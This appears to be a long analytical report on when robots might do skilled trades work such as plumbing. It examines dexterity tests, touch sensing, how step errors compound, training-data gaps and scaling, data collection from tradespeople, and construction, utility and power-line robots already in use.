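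Holson chose the tasks to expose four weaknesses of robots trained on demonstrations. These robots generally had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite all four. Turning a key, spreading peanut butter and peeling an orange looked much harder, and Holson thought hanging up a dress shirt might be 3 to 10 years away.

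He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company fine-tuned its existing model, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data per task. A version without the pretraining on robot data completed none of the tasks.

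Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robot couldn't hang up a shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which was against the rules. Epoch AI noticed that the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The robot also took about five times as long as a person.

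These results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, or 2032 at the earliest. He still expected reliability to take a long time, pointing out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He also thought that a different table, lighting or sock might make Physical Intelligence's robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

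This episode could support either an early or a late forecast for robot plumbers. An expert who picked tasks because they were hard still overestimated how long robots would take to achieve most of them. But the robots achieved only a first success on film, which is the earliest of the four events that a forecast date can refer to, and a 52% success rate at getting through a front door would be too low for a working plumber.

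### Robot hands and the sense of touch

Most robots in these experiments have a gripper with two flat fingers that open and close. The gripper is strong, simple and easy to control, but it can do little to move an object it is holding except let it slide. A person can pick up an Allen key in any convenient way and then shift it in the hand until it is positioned to turn a screw. To change its grip, a two-fingered robot usually has to put the key down or push it against something.

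Hands with more fingers are harder to build and control. Tesla's Optimus hand has 22 degrees of freedom (separate ways its parts can move), and cables drive the fingers because motors of the necessary size don't fit inside. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with a hand that also had 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most tasks.

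A fingertip sensor can measure how hard the finger is pressing, where the contact is, and whether the object is pulling sideways, which often warns of a slip. One common design puts a tiny camera behind a soft pad and calculates the forces from how the pad deforms. A force-torque sensor in the wrist measures the total push and twist on the hand. It can detect resistance from a nut, but it can't easily detect that the wrench is starting to slip from the fingers.

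Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, which engineers have been working on for a long time. A fingertip sensor also has to press against objects such as rusty nuts, while a camera can stay behind glass at a safe distance. Training is harder too, because the person steering a robot through a demonstration usually can't feel what it touches, so the recording shows work done without a sense of touch.

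Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics are betting that a wrist camera can substitute for touch. The camera is close enough to the fingers to show their rubber tips bending and the object deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can estimate the force from how far the knife sinks into the bread. Holson had assumed that peanut butter and keys would require force sensing. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote in a comment reproduced in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

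Cameras do less well, though, when the force is hard to see, as with brass, which doesn't squash like bread. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, models that relied on vision alone struggled to notice contact and respond to it. A simpler system with only the wrist camera reinserted the data-centre connector 36% of the time, and the data-centre robot did so much more often with a second camera overlooking the board. Under a sink there may be nowhere to put a second camera. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system for inserting and soldering cables in which cameras guide the movements, but a force sensor detects when a cable has stuck, and the robot then pulls back and tries again.

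The strongest evidence that better touch sensors alone won't solve the problem also comes from Xiang and colleagues. They gave some of the models touch sensors as well as cameras, and this did not meaningfully improve the results. They suspect that the sensors covered too little of the hand and that the models had trouble turning the readings into useful movements. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that dexterity depends on touch, could still be right, since the models may have had too little experience of touch to use it well.

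Some developers are now adding touch. Figure's Helix 02 combines touch sensors with cameras in the palms, and the company has shown it performing 61 actions in a row over four minutes. *FACT* (2026) presents a model that learns from force as well as movement, whose tests included tying shoelaces and uncapping a test tube.

Plumbers work by feel behind a valve because they can't see there, but a robot could find a hidden nut with a small camera on the end of a finger. After the DARPA challenge, Atkeson and colleagues recommended both touch-sensitive skin over the whole robot and "super-human" sensing, such as cameras on the wrists and feet. The robot could then tighten the nut with a motorised wrench that measures torque. Robots may therefore need a human-like sense of touch for fewer repairs than a comparison with human hands suggests, though a camera won't help much in dirty water or inside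 a wall packed with insulation.

### How small errors add up

If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *s*, the whole job succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. A plumber would count seven steps in the valve job, but a robot has to pick up, position, turn and put down each tool, so 40 is a more realistic number. A 40-step job succeeds about 13% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, 67% when each is 99% reliable, and 96% when each is 99.9% reliable.

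The *GaP* experiment shows this happening with a real robot. The robot had to plug a cable into seven ports in each of ten runs, five in ascending order and five in descending order. It succeeded in 64 of the 70 insertions, or 91%. The formula predicts that about 53% of runs would finish all seven ports, and six of the ten did. Each set of five runs had three failed insertions, but they spoiled three runs in ascending order and only one in descending order, where all three fell in the same run. Real failures often cluster like this because whatever caused the first is still there for the next, and the formula then underestimates the number of finished jobs.

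Retries help much more. Suppose the robot detects a share *r* of its failures in time to undo them, and retries those steps once with the same chance of success *s*. Each step then succeeds with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*rs*. The results over 40 steps are as follows.

| Success per attempt | No retries | One retry, all failures noticed and undone | One retry, 80% noticed and undone |
|---|---|---|---|
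| 95% | 13% | 90% | 62% |
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and always notices its mistakes is therefore more useful than one that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks. The formula also implies that a robot needs a success rate of about 98.9% on each action, including any retries, to finish a sequence as long as Figure's 61 actions half the time. A single video doesn't show how often the robot finishes, but a robot that can complete such a sequence at all must be fairly reliable at the individual actions.

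Noticing a failure can be harder than correcting it. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the hardest part of practical work for a humanoid to be recognising that something hasn't gone to plan, such as a cable sitting at the wrong angle, and then deciding what to do. The USB-C robot could easily tell whether it had succeeded, because a plug that is 6 millimetres deep is fully inserted. A pipe joint that will leak overnight may give no such clear sign.

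Retrying doesn't help when a failure makes another attempt impossible, such as when the robot twists a copper pipe until it tears. Suppose one failure in five is like this, and each attempt at a step has a 95% chance of success. Even if the robot notices every other failure and can retry as often as it likes, it will finish only about 66% of 40-step jobs. It can do better only by avoiding the damage, for example by limiting its force and stopping early. A robot that gives up and calls a plumber when a nut won't move would finish fewer jobs but be much safer to hire.

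### The sink valve, step by step

None of these experiments included a pipe joint, so the best available evidence on the valve job is the most similar task a robot has done for each step.

| Step | Nearest demonstrated skill | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagnose the leak | AI models that reason from pictures and readings | Getting a camera or finger to the wet spot |
| 2. Isolate the water | DRC-HUBO's valve turn in 2015, in about 3 minutes, with human operators | Finding the valve in a strange house, and stopping if it sticks |
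| 3. Clear the cabinet | Figure's robot tidying toys in unfamiliar homes | Darkness, little room, open bottles |
| 4. Loosen the corroded nut | Physical Intelligence's robot turning a key in a lock | Two wrenches at once, high force, a pipe that bends |
| 5. Fit the new valve | USB-C insertion, 93% successful in *GaP* | Starting a thread, and knowing when the nut is snug |
| 6. Test | Checking by depth and force that a plug is fully in | Finding a slow drip |
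| 7. Explain the result | Conversation with a language model | Very little |

The fifth step may be easier for a robot than it looks. A robot with a force sensor could detect the sharp rise in resistance when the nut becomes snug, and it can measure the final part-turn more accurately than most people. Getting the nut onto its thread without cross-threading it is probably harder, and resembles the alignment problems that laboratories already study.

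None of the experiments closely matches the fourth step. Turning a key in a working lock takes little force, but loosening a corroded nut may take nearly as much as the pipe can withstand. It may also take two hands pulling against each other to keep that force off the pipe. Two-handed assembly has some of the weakest results in simulation, even though the simulated parts aren't corroded.

A robot might be able to avoid loosening the old nut. If enough straight pipe sticks out of the wall, the robot could cut the pipe behind the nut and push on a valve that needs no tools to install. A powered pipe cutter clamps itself in place and does most of the cutting. But each cut uses up some of the straight pipe that the new valve needs, and after one or two bad cuts, somebody would have to open the wall.

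## Arguments about training data and the speed of progress

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. No comparable stock of data exists for robot movements, especially for repair tasks such as loosening corroded nuts. Roboticists disagree about how much of this data robots will need and how long it will take to collect.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known figure supporting a forecast of slow progress comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), a Science Robotics editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot data set reported by then held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had worked for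 most of a year to make it. At that rate, the amount of robot data would take 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg cites the first figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation, but a rough version is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), a token averages three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute, 24 hours a day.

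15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

Images would add to that. In the hours that robot companies count in, 100,000 years is about 877 million.

The wait will be shorter if companies collect data faster, and they already do. Nvidia trained its latest robot model, GR00T 2, on 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots (2.7 years), 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers and about 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore (46 years), according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. O’Shei (2026) reported in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that Nvidia has a million hours of human recordings in total and has released a tenth of them. If the largest collection doubled every year from a million hours, it would reach 877 million hours in 2036.

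Goldberg would not count most of those hours, because robots need video combined with motion commands, and a video of a person contains no commands. If only the teleoperated hours count, Nvidia is still short by a factor of about 37,000.

A better objection is that a robot plumber may not need as much data as a chatbot, which has to handle subjects as different as tax law and Portuguese. A four-year apprenticeship at 2,000 hours a year is 8,000 hours, a little less than one year of non-stop recording. The apprentice also learned to handle things as a child, but counting every waking hour to age 18 adds only about 12 years of recording. A person therefore learns the trade from several thousand times less experience than Goldberg's figure. Today's training methods are much less efficient than a human brain, and nobody knows how quickly that will change.

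Goldberg believes general-purpose robots will come. In the editorial, he cites the gap as a reason to build useful robots now by combining AI with older engineering methods based on geometry and physics. The Robot Report described a heated debate among roboticists over whether to take this approach. Goldberg has a stake in the debate because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines built this way.

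### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however many billions investors spend on training them. Human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. Two videos of a plumber giving a compression nut its last half-turn can look identical even if the plumber pulls twice as hard in one of them, and a robot can't learn which pull was right from a thousand more such videos.

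Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In the essay, Brooks still forecasts plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, or about 2040, but expects them to look like neither today's humanoids nor people.

The claim about dexterity can be partly tested, and the results so far are mixed. Within about three months of Brooks's essay, a Physical Intelligence robot had done Holson's key and peanut-butter tasks using only cameras, though it was not a humanoid. But humanoids were still struggling with hammers in August 2026, and no company has shown a hand that matches a person's. Brooks's argument is strongest for metal fittings, which are common in plumbing, because a camera can't see the force on them.

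Researchers have hardly begun to record touch, although they have the tools to do so. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of mostly professional activities, recorded with a wearable system that captures video, body and finger movements, and touch. Nvidia's collection of human video is ten thousand times larger. If Brooks is right, the size of Nvidia's collection matters much less than the size of EgoExplorer's, and the relevant data gap is nearly as wide as it was in 2025.

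### Robots that gather their own data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects working robots to end the shortage of training data. He argues that once robots are useful enough for people to want them, they can record everything they do and learn from it. As they improve, they will attract more customers and record more data. Levine calls this a "self-improvement flywheel", and in 2025 gave a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run households entirely by themselves, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

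The time needed to collect the data depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to record 877 million hours, while a million robots would need about five months. Levine's date therefore depends on robots becoming good enough to sell in large numbers before they have been trained on all that data.

Goldberg also believes that working robots can collect the data needed to improve them, and he has seen this happen at Ambi. Its machines gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, though they still drop one a few times an hour and a person has to step in. Goldberg would start with a narrow job, use conventional engineering to get the robot working, and then expand to similar jobs, whereas Levine expects a general-purpose robot to get started in ordinary homes. Physical Intelligence's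 results in homes its robots had not seen before make Levine's view more plausible than it was when Goldberg wrote, though Levine also has a financial interest in that view because he is raising money for a company based on it.

Robots can collect training data only from work people let them do, which is a problem for the trades. A million household robots could record two billion hours a year of dishwashing and laundry but hardly any work on corroded nuts. People would not tolerate a robot that drops something a few times an hour in a house with the water on, though they can in a parcel depot. The cycle of deploying repair robots and improving them with the data they collect would probably have to start in new buildings, where a pressure test reveals bad joints before anyone moves in, or with a robot that hands tools to a plumber and watches. Even if Levine is right about households in 2030,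 repair robots could be just starting to collect data then.

### What more data has bought so far

More training data makes robots better. Nvidia announced what it called the first scaling law for robot dexterity, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance. Increasing first-person human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion, in tests that included robot hands with 22 degrees of freedom. 易 reported that with GR00T 2, more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. These results come from Nvidia's own tests, and the "progress" measure gives credit for partly finished work.

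The results also suggest how much data reliability could require. The extra video removed two-fifths of GR00T 2's shortfall. If each further expansion by the same factor removed two-fifths of what remained, progress would reach 99% after nearly seven more. Even if each expansion only tripled the data, the total would be about 600 million hours, which is close to Goldberg's figure. Extrapolating the trend that far is unreliable, and better methods could change it, but video alone looks like a slow route to a robot that someone could leave to work alone in a customer's kitchen.

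GR00T 2 can use human video because it is a "world action model", which predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move. A video of a person shows what happens when someone tries to fit a part into a slot, even though it contains no robot commands. In one test, a robot succeeded 65% of the time at lining a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetting the paper. It had learned that task only from people's demonstrations, though it still needed general data on how its own body moves.

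Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. A few demonstrations of a task helped far more than much more video would have.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia's own account, reports the first result as 40 of the 50 tasks completed at least once, a different measure that makes the result sound better. The jump to 95% is the strongest evidence against the 100,000-year argument, since it suggests that a well-prepared robot can learn a new task from almost no data.

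Learning from five demonstrations doesn't carry over neatly to repairs. The five recordings totaled less than three minutes, so each lasted about half a minute, far less than it takes to fit a valve. Repairs are also harder to demonstrate repeatedly than plugging in a cable, because a corroded nut is much easier to turn once it has been loosened.

### Practice in simulation

In a simulator, thousands of robots can practise at once without breaking anything. Goldberg says this works well for flying and walking but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation, because small errors in the simulated friction or shape of a contact ruin the result. An inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

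Simulators have improved since. In November 2026 Nvidia released a version of its training software, Isaac Lab, that can model cables, cloth and many-jointed hands. In one dexterity test, it trained robots up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version. Docca reports that the German startup MicroAGI uses it to teach a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, which is close to some of what a network installer does.

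Simulation should help with installation sooner than with old pipework, because a new cable and socket have known dimensions, while nobody knows the friction in a particular forty-year-old thread until they turn it. Developers can partly get around this by varying the simulated friction at random, so that the robot learns to cope with whatever it meets. That could teach it to increase its pull gradually and stop when the pipe begins to twist, as long as the simulated pipe twists the way copper does.

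### Recording people at work

The cheapest way to get more data is to pay people to wear cameras while they do their usual work. A Chinese clothing factory pays its sewing-machine operators an extra 10 yuan an hour to do this, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of footage in two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes Indian factory workers wearing GoPro cameras for the same purpose. Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. KEYT reported that the company considers this "nowhere near enough" and guesses that household chores alone require "probably billions of hours".

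Some companies provide free services in exchange for footage. A writer at The Free Press had two cleaners and a private chef come to a Brooklyn flat for free, all wearing baseball caps with cameras attached. According to Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data*, MicroAGI's recording app, Shift, has also offered free cleaning in New York and pays people $20 an hour plus bonuses to film their own work.

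On 6 October 2026, the AI data company HUMXN announced that it would pay for and record selected plumbing, electrical, heating and air-conditioning visits in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, along with duct and carpet cleaning (HUMXN, 2026). HUMXN pays a local service company its usual fee, so the homeowner pays nothing, and licenses the recordings to AI and robotics developers. It chose three dissimilar cities because a plumbing job in an old Chicago property may have little in common with one in Miami.

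Homeowners have to agree to the recording before the visit, and HUMXN reviews every request. Tech Times UK's *AI Firm Offers Free Home Repairs* (2026) lists large renovations, new construction, roofing and emergency calls among the jobs the offer excludes, and says a job should normally take no more than about a day. HUMXN says it blurs or removes faces, names, mail and screens before sharing the footage, and leaves out addresses. Ten days after the launch, it said ironworkers were also sending it recordings from a building site.

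Because the home visits exclude new construction, they cover almost only service work, which is what robot data sets lack most. A recording can show what the plumber looks at first, which tests come next, which tools the plumber uses, what happens when the first plan fails, and how the plumber decides that the job is done. Written guides leave most of that out. But the visits also exclude emergencies such as burst pipes, so the recordings don't show the decisions plumbers make while water is leaking into a home.

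HUMXN describes its equipment as "wearable capture technology" that records from the technician's point of view. If that means a camera and a microphone, the recordings won't include force measurements. Often they won't show the hands either, since a plumber reaching behind a basin works by feel while a chest camera films the cabinet door. They will also lack the plumber's reasons unless someone asks for them, and they will end before anyone knows whether the joint held. HUMXN could fix much of this cheaply by using a wrench that logs torque, having the technician talk through the job, and phoning the customer a month later.

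### How many plumbing jobs would be enough

Any estimate of the number of recordings needed rests on guesses, but it at least shows whether the task is absurd. This one assumes that household plumbing consists of 50 common repairs, each with 20 versions that differ enough to matter, depending on the pipe, the fitting and its age. It also assumes that a robot should see a job in about 100 homes, because Physical Intelligence's robots did as well in new rooms as in familiar ones at roughly that number. The remaining assumptions are that a visit lasts an hour and a half and costs $300, and that a plumber makes 1,000 visits a year.

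| If the robot | Recorded jobs | Hours | Cost | Plumbers recording for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns all versions of a repair together | 5,000 | 7,500 | $1.5 million | 5 |
| Has to learn each version separately | 100,000 | 150,000 | $30 million | 100 |
| Also needs 100 examples of faults that occur once in 10,000 calls | 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | $300 million | 1,000 |

The 100-home figure comes from recordings of robots doing simple chores, which are more useful for training per hour than video of people, so any row could be too low by a factor of ten. Even so, the middle row requires fewer hours than Micro1 receives in a month. Recording the hours in the last row would occupy about 0.2% of plumbers and pipefitters in the United States. Krishnaswamy asked whether it wouldn't be easier just to pay a plumber. At this scale the answer is fairly clearly no, because $30 million would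 pay about 500 plumbers for a year, whereas a company could use the recordings in every robot it sold.

A shortage of money or hours is therefore unlikely to delay a plumbing data set. The bigger worry is that even a million videos, without sound or force data, might not teach a robot how hard to pull. It would need to learn that by practicing on real fittings. Plumbers throw away old valves every day, often with a length of pipe still attached. A laboratory could collect them in bulk, clamp them to a bench and let robots practice on them without concern for damage.

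### Could AI speed up robotics research?

Much of robotics is software, and AI agents have started to write it. Docca describes "agentic robotics", in which general AI models write readable code for physical robots, as one of the main themes of the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026. Researchers can also have agents set up the simulations where robots train. MicroAGI has automated building the simulation for its Ethernet task and calibrating it, which is the tedious work of making it behave like the real thing. An agent can also run GR00T 2's skills in sequence and recover when one fails.

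General models can control robots themselves. The AI company Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. A specialised model had recently ranked sixth on that benchmark with 7.6%, according to 易. The scores may not cover the same tasks, but the difference is very large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120. Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, joked at the conference that winter was coming for people who build specialised models for robots.

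GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to respond each time, however, which is too slow to correct a slipping wrench. The fast version of GR00T 2 predicts its next movements in about 0.124 seconds, roughly 150 times faster. For now, general models are better suited to planning the work than to moving the arms, though faster chips would narrow the gap in speed without any new data from robots doing physical work.

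How much all this could shorten a forecast depends on how much of the work is software. If software takes up a share *p* of a project's time and AI does it *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a robot would take ten years to develop and AI made the software work ten times faster, the robot would arrive in 5.5 years if software were half the project, or 2.8 years if it were four-fifths. Even if the software work took no time, the rest would take five years in the first case and two in the second. AI can also reduce this remaining work by finding training methods that need fewer demonstrations, or by working out from a robot's logs why it failed, which could save many further attempts. A forecaster who expects AI to transform software research should therefore bring forward the date for robot plumbers, but by less than the date for anything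 that runs entirely on a computer.

Software may be unable to learn some things until somebody records them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves going without people, which would presumably include repairing their own pipes and wiring. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Part of their argument concerns tacit knowledge, the kind people use without being able to write it down. An agent that had read every plumbing manual would still have to learn by experiment how a nut feels just before the pipe gives.

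Physical trials also take time, though some could be finished in weeks. To be 95% confident that a robot fails to fit fewer than one valve in 1,000 properly, a company would need to see it fit about 3,000 in a row without a failure. At an hour and a half each, 50 robots working eight hours a day could do that in under two weeks. Finding 3,000 valves worn enough for the test would take longer, and so would finding out whether the robots' fingers wear out. To learn whether the joints still hold after a year, the company must either wait a year or rely on a harsher test that imitates a year's wear. AI can help design that test, but it can't make the joints age faster.

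## Robots already used on building sites, in pipes and on power lines

Specialised robots have done small parts of the trades' work for years, without millions of hours of training video. Contractors have paid for some of them since before most vision-language-action models (VLAs) existed, so there is a record of how they perform on real sites as well as in tests.

### Drilling ceilings for pipes and cables

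In a large building, pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from anchors in the ceiling, and each anchor needs a hole. In October 2020, the toolmaker Hilti launched the Jaibot, a robot that drills these holes, according to Walls & Ceilings (2020). The Jaibot takes the hole positions from a building information model (BIM), a 3D digital plan of the building and everything that goes into it. An operator drives the robot to each spot, where it finds its exact position with a surveying instrument and drills every hole within reach.

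*Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations* (Xu, Holgate and colleagues, 2021) reports the best data, from a Dubai skyscraper in September 2020. In a basement test, the robot drilled at least 400 holes in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, compared with about 270 seconds by hand. On the tower's upper floors it took 86.5 seconds per hole, still three times as fast as a person. But it ran for only 3.86 hours a day on average and drilled 1,537 holes in nine days, or 171 a day. At a rent of 2,500 dirhams a day, each hole cost about 14.6 dirhams, against 5.85 by hand. This comparison slightly overstates the robot's disadvantage, because people drilling by hand on those floors would have lost time too.

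Most of the lost time came from other trades' work being in the way, design changes and waiting for approved drawings. The robot could not start without those drawings, which held up everyone scheduled after it. Where the building differed from the model, the robot could not detect the difference and would "continue to drill according to plan". Ninety-six holes, about 6%, failed. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Hilti and the main contractor, so they had little reason to make the robot look bad.

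A contractor in Austin, Texas, had a better experience. *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025) reports that one operator used the robot to drill 355 of 378 planned holes in 12 working hours, about one every two minutes including the marking out. The robot did not need marks on the floor, so the crew could drill before the ground-floor slab was in place, which took roughly two weeks off the schedule. That was worth far more than the hours saved on drilling. The trades also had to agree on their anchor positions earlier than usual.

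For a health centre in Phoenix that needed 10,000 holes drilled, the robot's estimated output was 500 holes a day, compared with 300 for three crews drilling by hand. Using the robot still cost about 6% more in total, with rental at $15,000 a month.

Hilti has since extended the Jaibot to corrugated metal ceilings and concrete walls, and it can now detect obstacles and work around them, according to Heavy Equipment Guide. A specialised robot needs a new version to drill walls as well as ceilings, whereas an electrician can do both without new training. People still prepare the model, drive the machine, change the drill bits, deal with the failed holes and hang all the pipes.

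### Layout, drywall, rebar and bricks

Before workers build walls or run pipes, they have to mark the positions on the floor. Dusty Robotics began selling a service in mid-2020 that does this with a small wheeled printer. The printer cut layout time on a 13-storey apartment building from five days to one, according to the company's chief executive in Robotics 24/7's *Dusty Robotics Raises $16.5M Series A for Construction Automation*. Company figures published in The Robot Report put the area printed in the first quarter of 2022 at more than 25 million square feet. DPR, a contractor, said it had used the printer on sixteen projects.

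*Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) reports a less favourable, independent test of a similar robot, HP's SitePrint. It compared the robot with two people using a surveying instrument and chalk lines on an area of 9 square metres. The robot printed faster, but it took more than 15 minutes to set up, compared with 8 for the people, and finished about four minutes later overall. If set-up time stays fixed and printing time grows with the area, the robot would take as long as the people at about 20 square metres, the size of a large living room. Set-up time is therefore a much more serious problem in a bathroom than on an office floor.

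As in Austin, the larger gain from layout robots may come from reorganising the work. In Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138*, Dusty's co-founder describes a project where printing every trade's layout at the start gave the mechanical crew a clear floor, and its productivity doubled. This account comes from the company selling the robots, but the mechanism is plausible.

Canvas makes a robot that sprays joint compound onto drywall and sands it. Estimates for a large commercial project were that it would do the work in half the time and at 8% lower cost, with a crew of about the same size. It would save time mainly because the compound was applied differently and dried faster. TyBot, a robot that ties the steel bars in concrete bridge decks, cut the tying crew on a Louisiana bridge from six people to two. But it needs a deck of at least 900 square metres and can work only as fast as the crew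 placing the bars ahead of it, so it would have been busy just one or two days a week.

A newer machine from a company called Raise installs the brackets that hold a building's outer panels. *A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment*, published in July 2026, is the company's own account of its first ten sites. The robots had worked 4,528 hours in about two years, only slightly more than one full-time worker would have.

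| Machine and first use | Task | What people still do | Known use | Productivity or accuracy | What became of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaibot, 2020 | Drills ceilings | Prepare the model, drive the robot, hang the pipes | Sites in several countries | 86.5 seconds a hole, but under 4 hours' use a day | Hilti is a large toolmaker and has kept developing it |
| Dusty FieldPrinter, 2020 | Prints floor layouts | Prepare the plans, then build | 25 million square feet in one quarter of 2022 (maker's figure) | Five days cut to one (maker's figure) | Still one of the most tested brands in 2026 |
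| Canvas, 2020 | Finishes drywall | Hang the boards, operate the robot | At least four large US contractors | Half the time, 8% cheaper (estimates) | Contractors were using it more in 2025 |
| TyBot, 2017 | Ties steel bars | Place the bars, tie the blocked ones | Mostly bridges | Crew of six cut to two | Went on to develop a robot that places bars |
| Raise's robot, 2024 | Installs façade brackets | Move it between floors, prepare the model | 10 US sites | Average error under 2 mm (maker's figure) | Brought out a faster wheeled base in 2026 |

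Each of the five makers either lasted at least several years or is still young, but machines that failed quickly leave fewer records, so the table probably makes the industry look more successful than it is. Ten construction robots used on real projects, including earlier versions of some in the table, cut costs by an estimated 13% on average. Four of the ten raised costs, and most needed an operator nearby.

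Construction Robotics, an American company, launched a bricklaying robot called SAM in 2015. The company said SAM could lay about 3,000 bricks a day, against roughly 500 for a mason, but masons still had to smooth the mortar and build the corners. SAM has stayed rare, though the company survived. It later put much of its effort into a simpler machine that lifts heavy blocks while a mason guides them into place.

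Elevator shafts suit robots better, since the walls are bare and the floors are similar. The elevator maker Schindler has a robot that climbs the shaft and drills holes for the anchor bolts, and fitters then install the rails and doors. Installing parts is harder for a robot. *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024) describes a robot that fastened a part to concrete in a narrow space, but its designers called it a concept that they had not tested extensively.

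### Gas mains, sewers, power lines and solar farms

Utilities have used robots for maintenance as well as installation, so their machines are more relevant to service work. Sewer contractors have sent camera crawlers through pipes for decades, with a person watching the pictures and deciding what needs repair. One common repair, which avoids digging up the street, is to line the old pipe with a resin-soaked sleeve that hardens in place. The sleeve also covers the openings where houses connect, so an operator sends in a remote-controlled cutter to reopen them.

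CISBOT, built by the American company ULC, repairs old cast-iron gas mains, which can have a joint every 12 feet or so. Gas utilities in New York and London began using it in the 2010s. A crew digs one pit and puts the robot into the main while gas is still flowing. An operator then steers it from joint to joint, and the robot drills into each one and injects sealant. Without the robot, the crew would have to dig down to every joint. The industrial group SPX bought ULC in 2020.

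CISBOT repairs hidden leaks in old pipes, as plumbers do, but under conditions that suit a robot. Each joint needs the same repair, the main is wide enough for a machine, and a trained operator makes the decisions. The pipes behind a kitchen wall are too narrow for the robot, and the next fault may be of a different kind.

Utilities use robots on power lines to keep workers safe. Crews often repair lines with the current on so that customers keep their supply, and a mistake can kill a worker. Kyushu Electric Power in Japan started developing robots for this work in the 1980s. In China, State Grid has used robots since about 2019 to strip insulation from live 10,000-volt lines and clamp on new connections. A crew still drives the truck, raises the robot on an insulated boom and supervises from the ground. In 2024 the Japanese railway company JR West began using a large machine with a humanoid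 upper body to paint supports and cut branches beside its overhead lines. An operator in the truck sees through the machine's cameras and controls its arms.

Four decades after the work at Kyushu Electric began, Japan still employs line workers. Robots took over some dangerous movements, while people still plan the work and handle unusual cases. An electrician could benefit from a similar division of labour, but a utility can justify a truck, a boom and a crew for a robot more easily than a firm replacing a light switch can.

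Installing panels on a solar farm is repetitive, factory-like work, with thousands of identical panels set in long rows. In 2024 the energy company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels into place, and said it could halve the time and cost of that work. Electricians still do the wiring. Even such repetitive work has not guaranteed robot makers a business. Sarcos, which had also been developing a solar-panel robot, stopped commercialising its hardware in late 2023 and turned to software.

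### How many contractors use robots

Robots on building sites mostly measure and mark, and people still do nearly all the physical work. BuiltWorlds (2026), which researches construction technology, reported that 79% of surveyed contractors used robots on site to some degree in 2026, up from 29% in 2025, but 32% had only piloted one. A more detailed summary, BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), reported that 19% used robots selectively and 16% regularly, while nobody called them a standard part of operations. Layout was the most common use, at 45%, followed by scanning or documenting what had been built, at 35%. No other use exceeded 6%.

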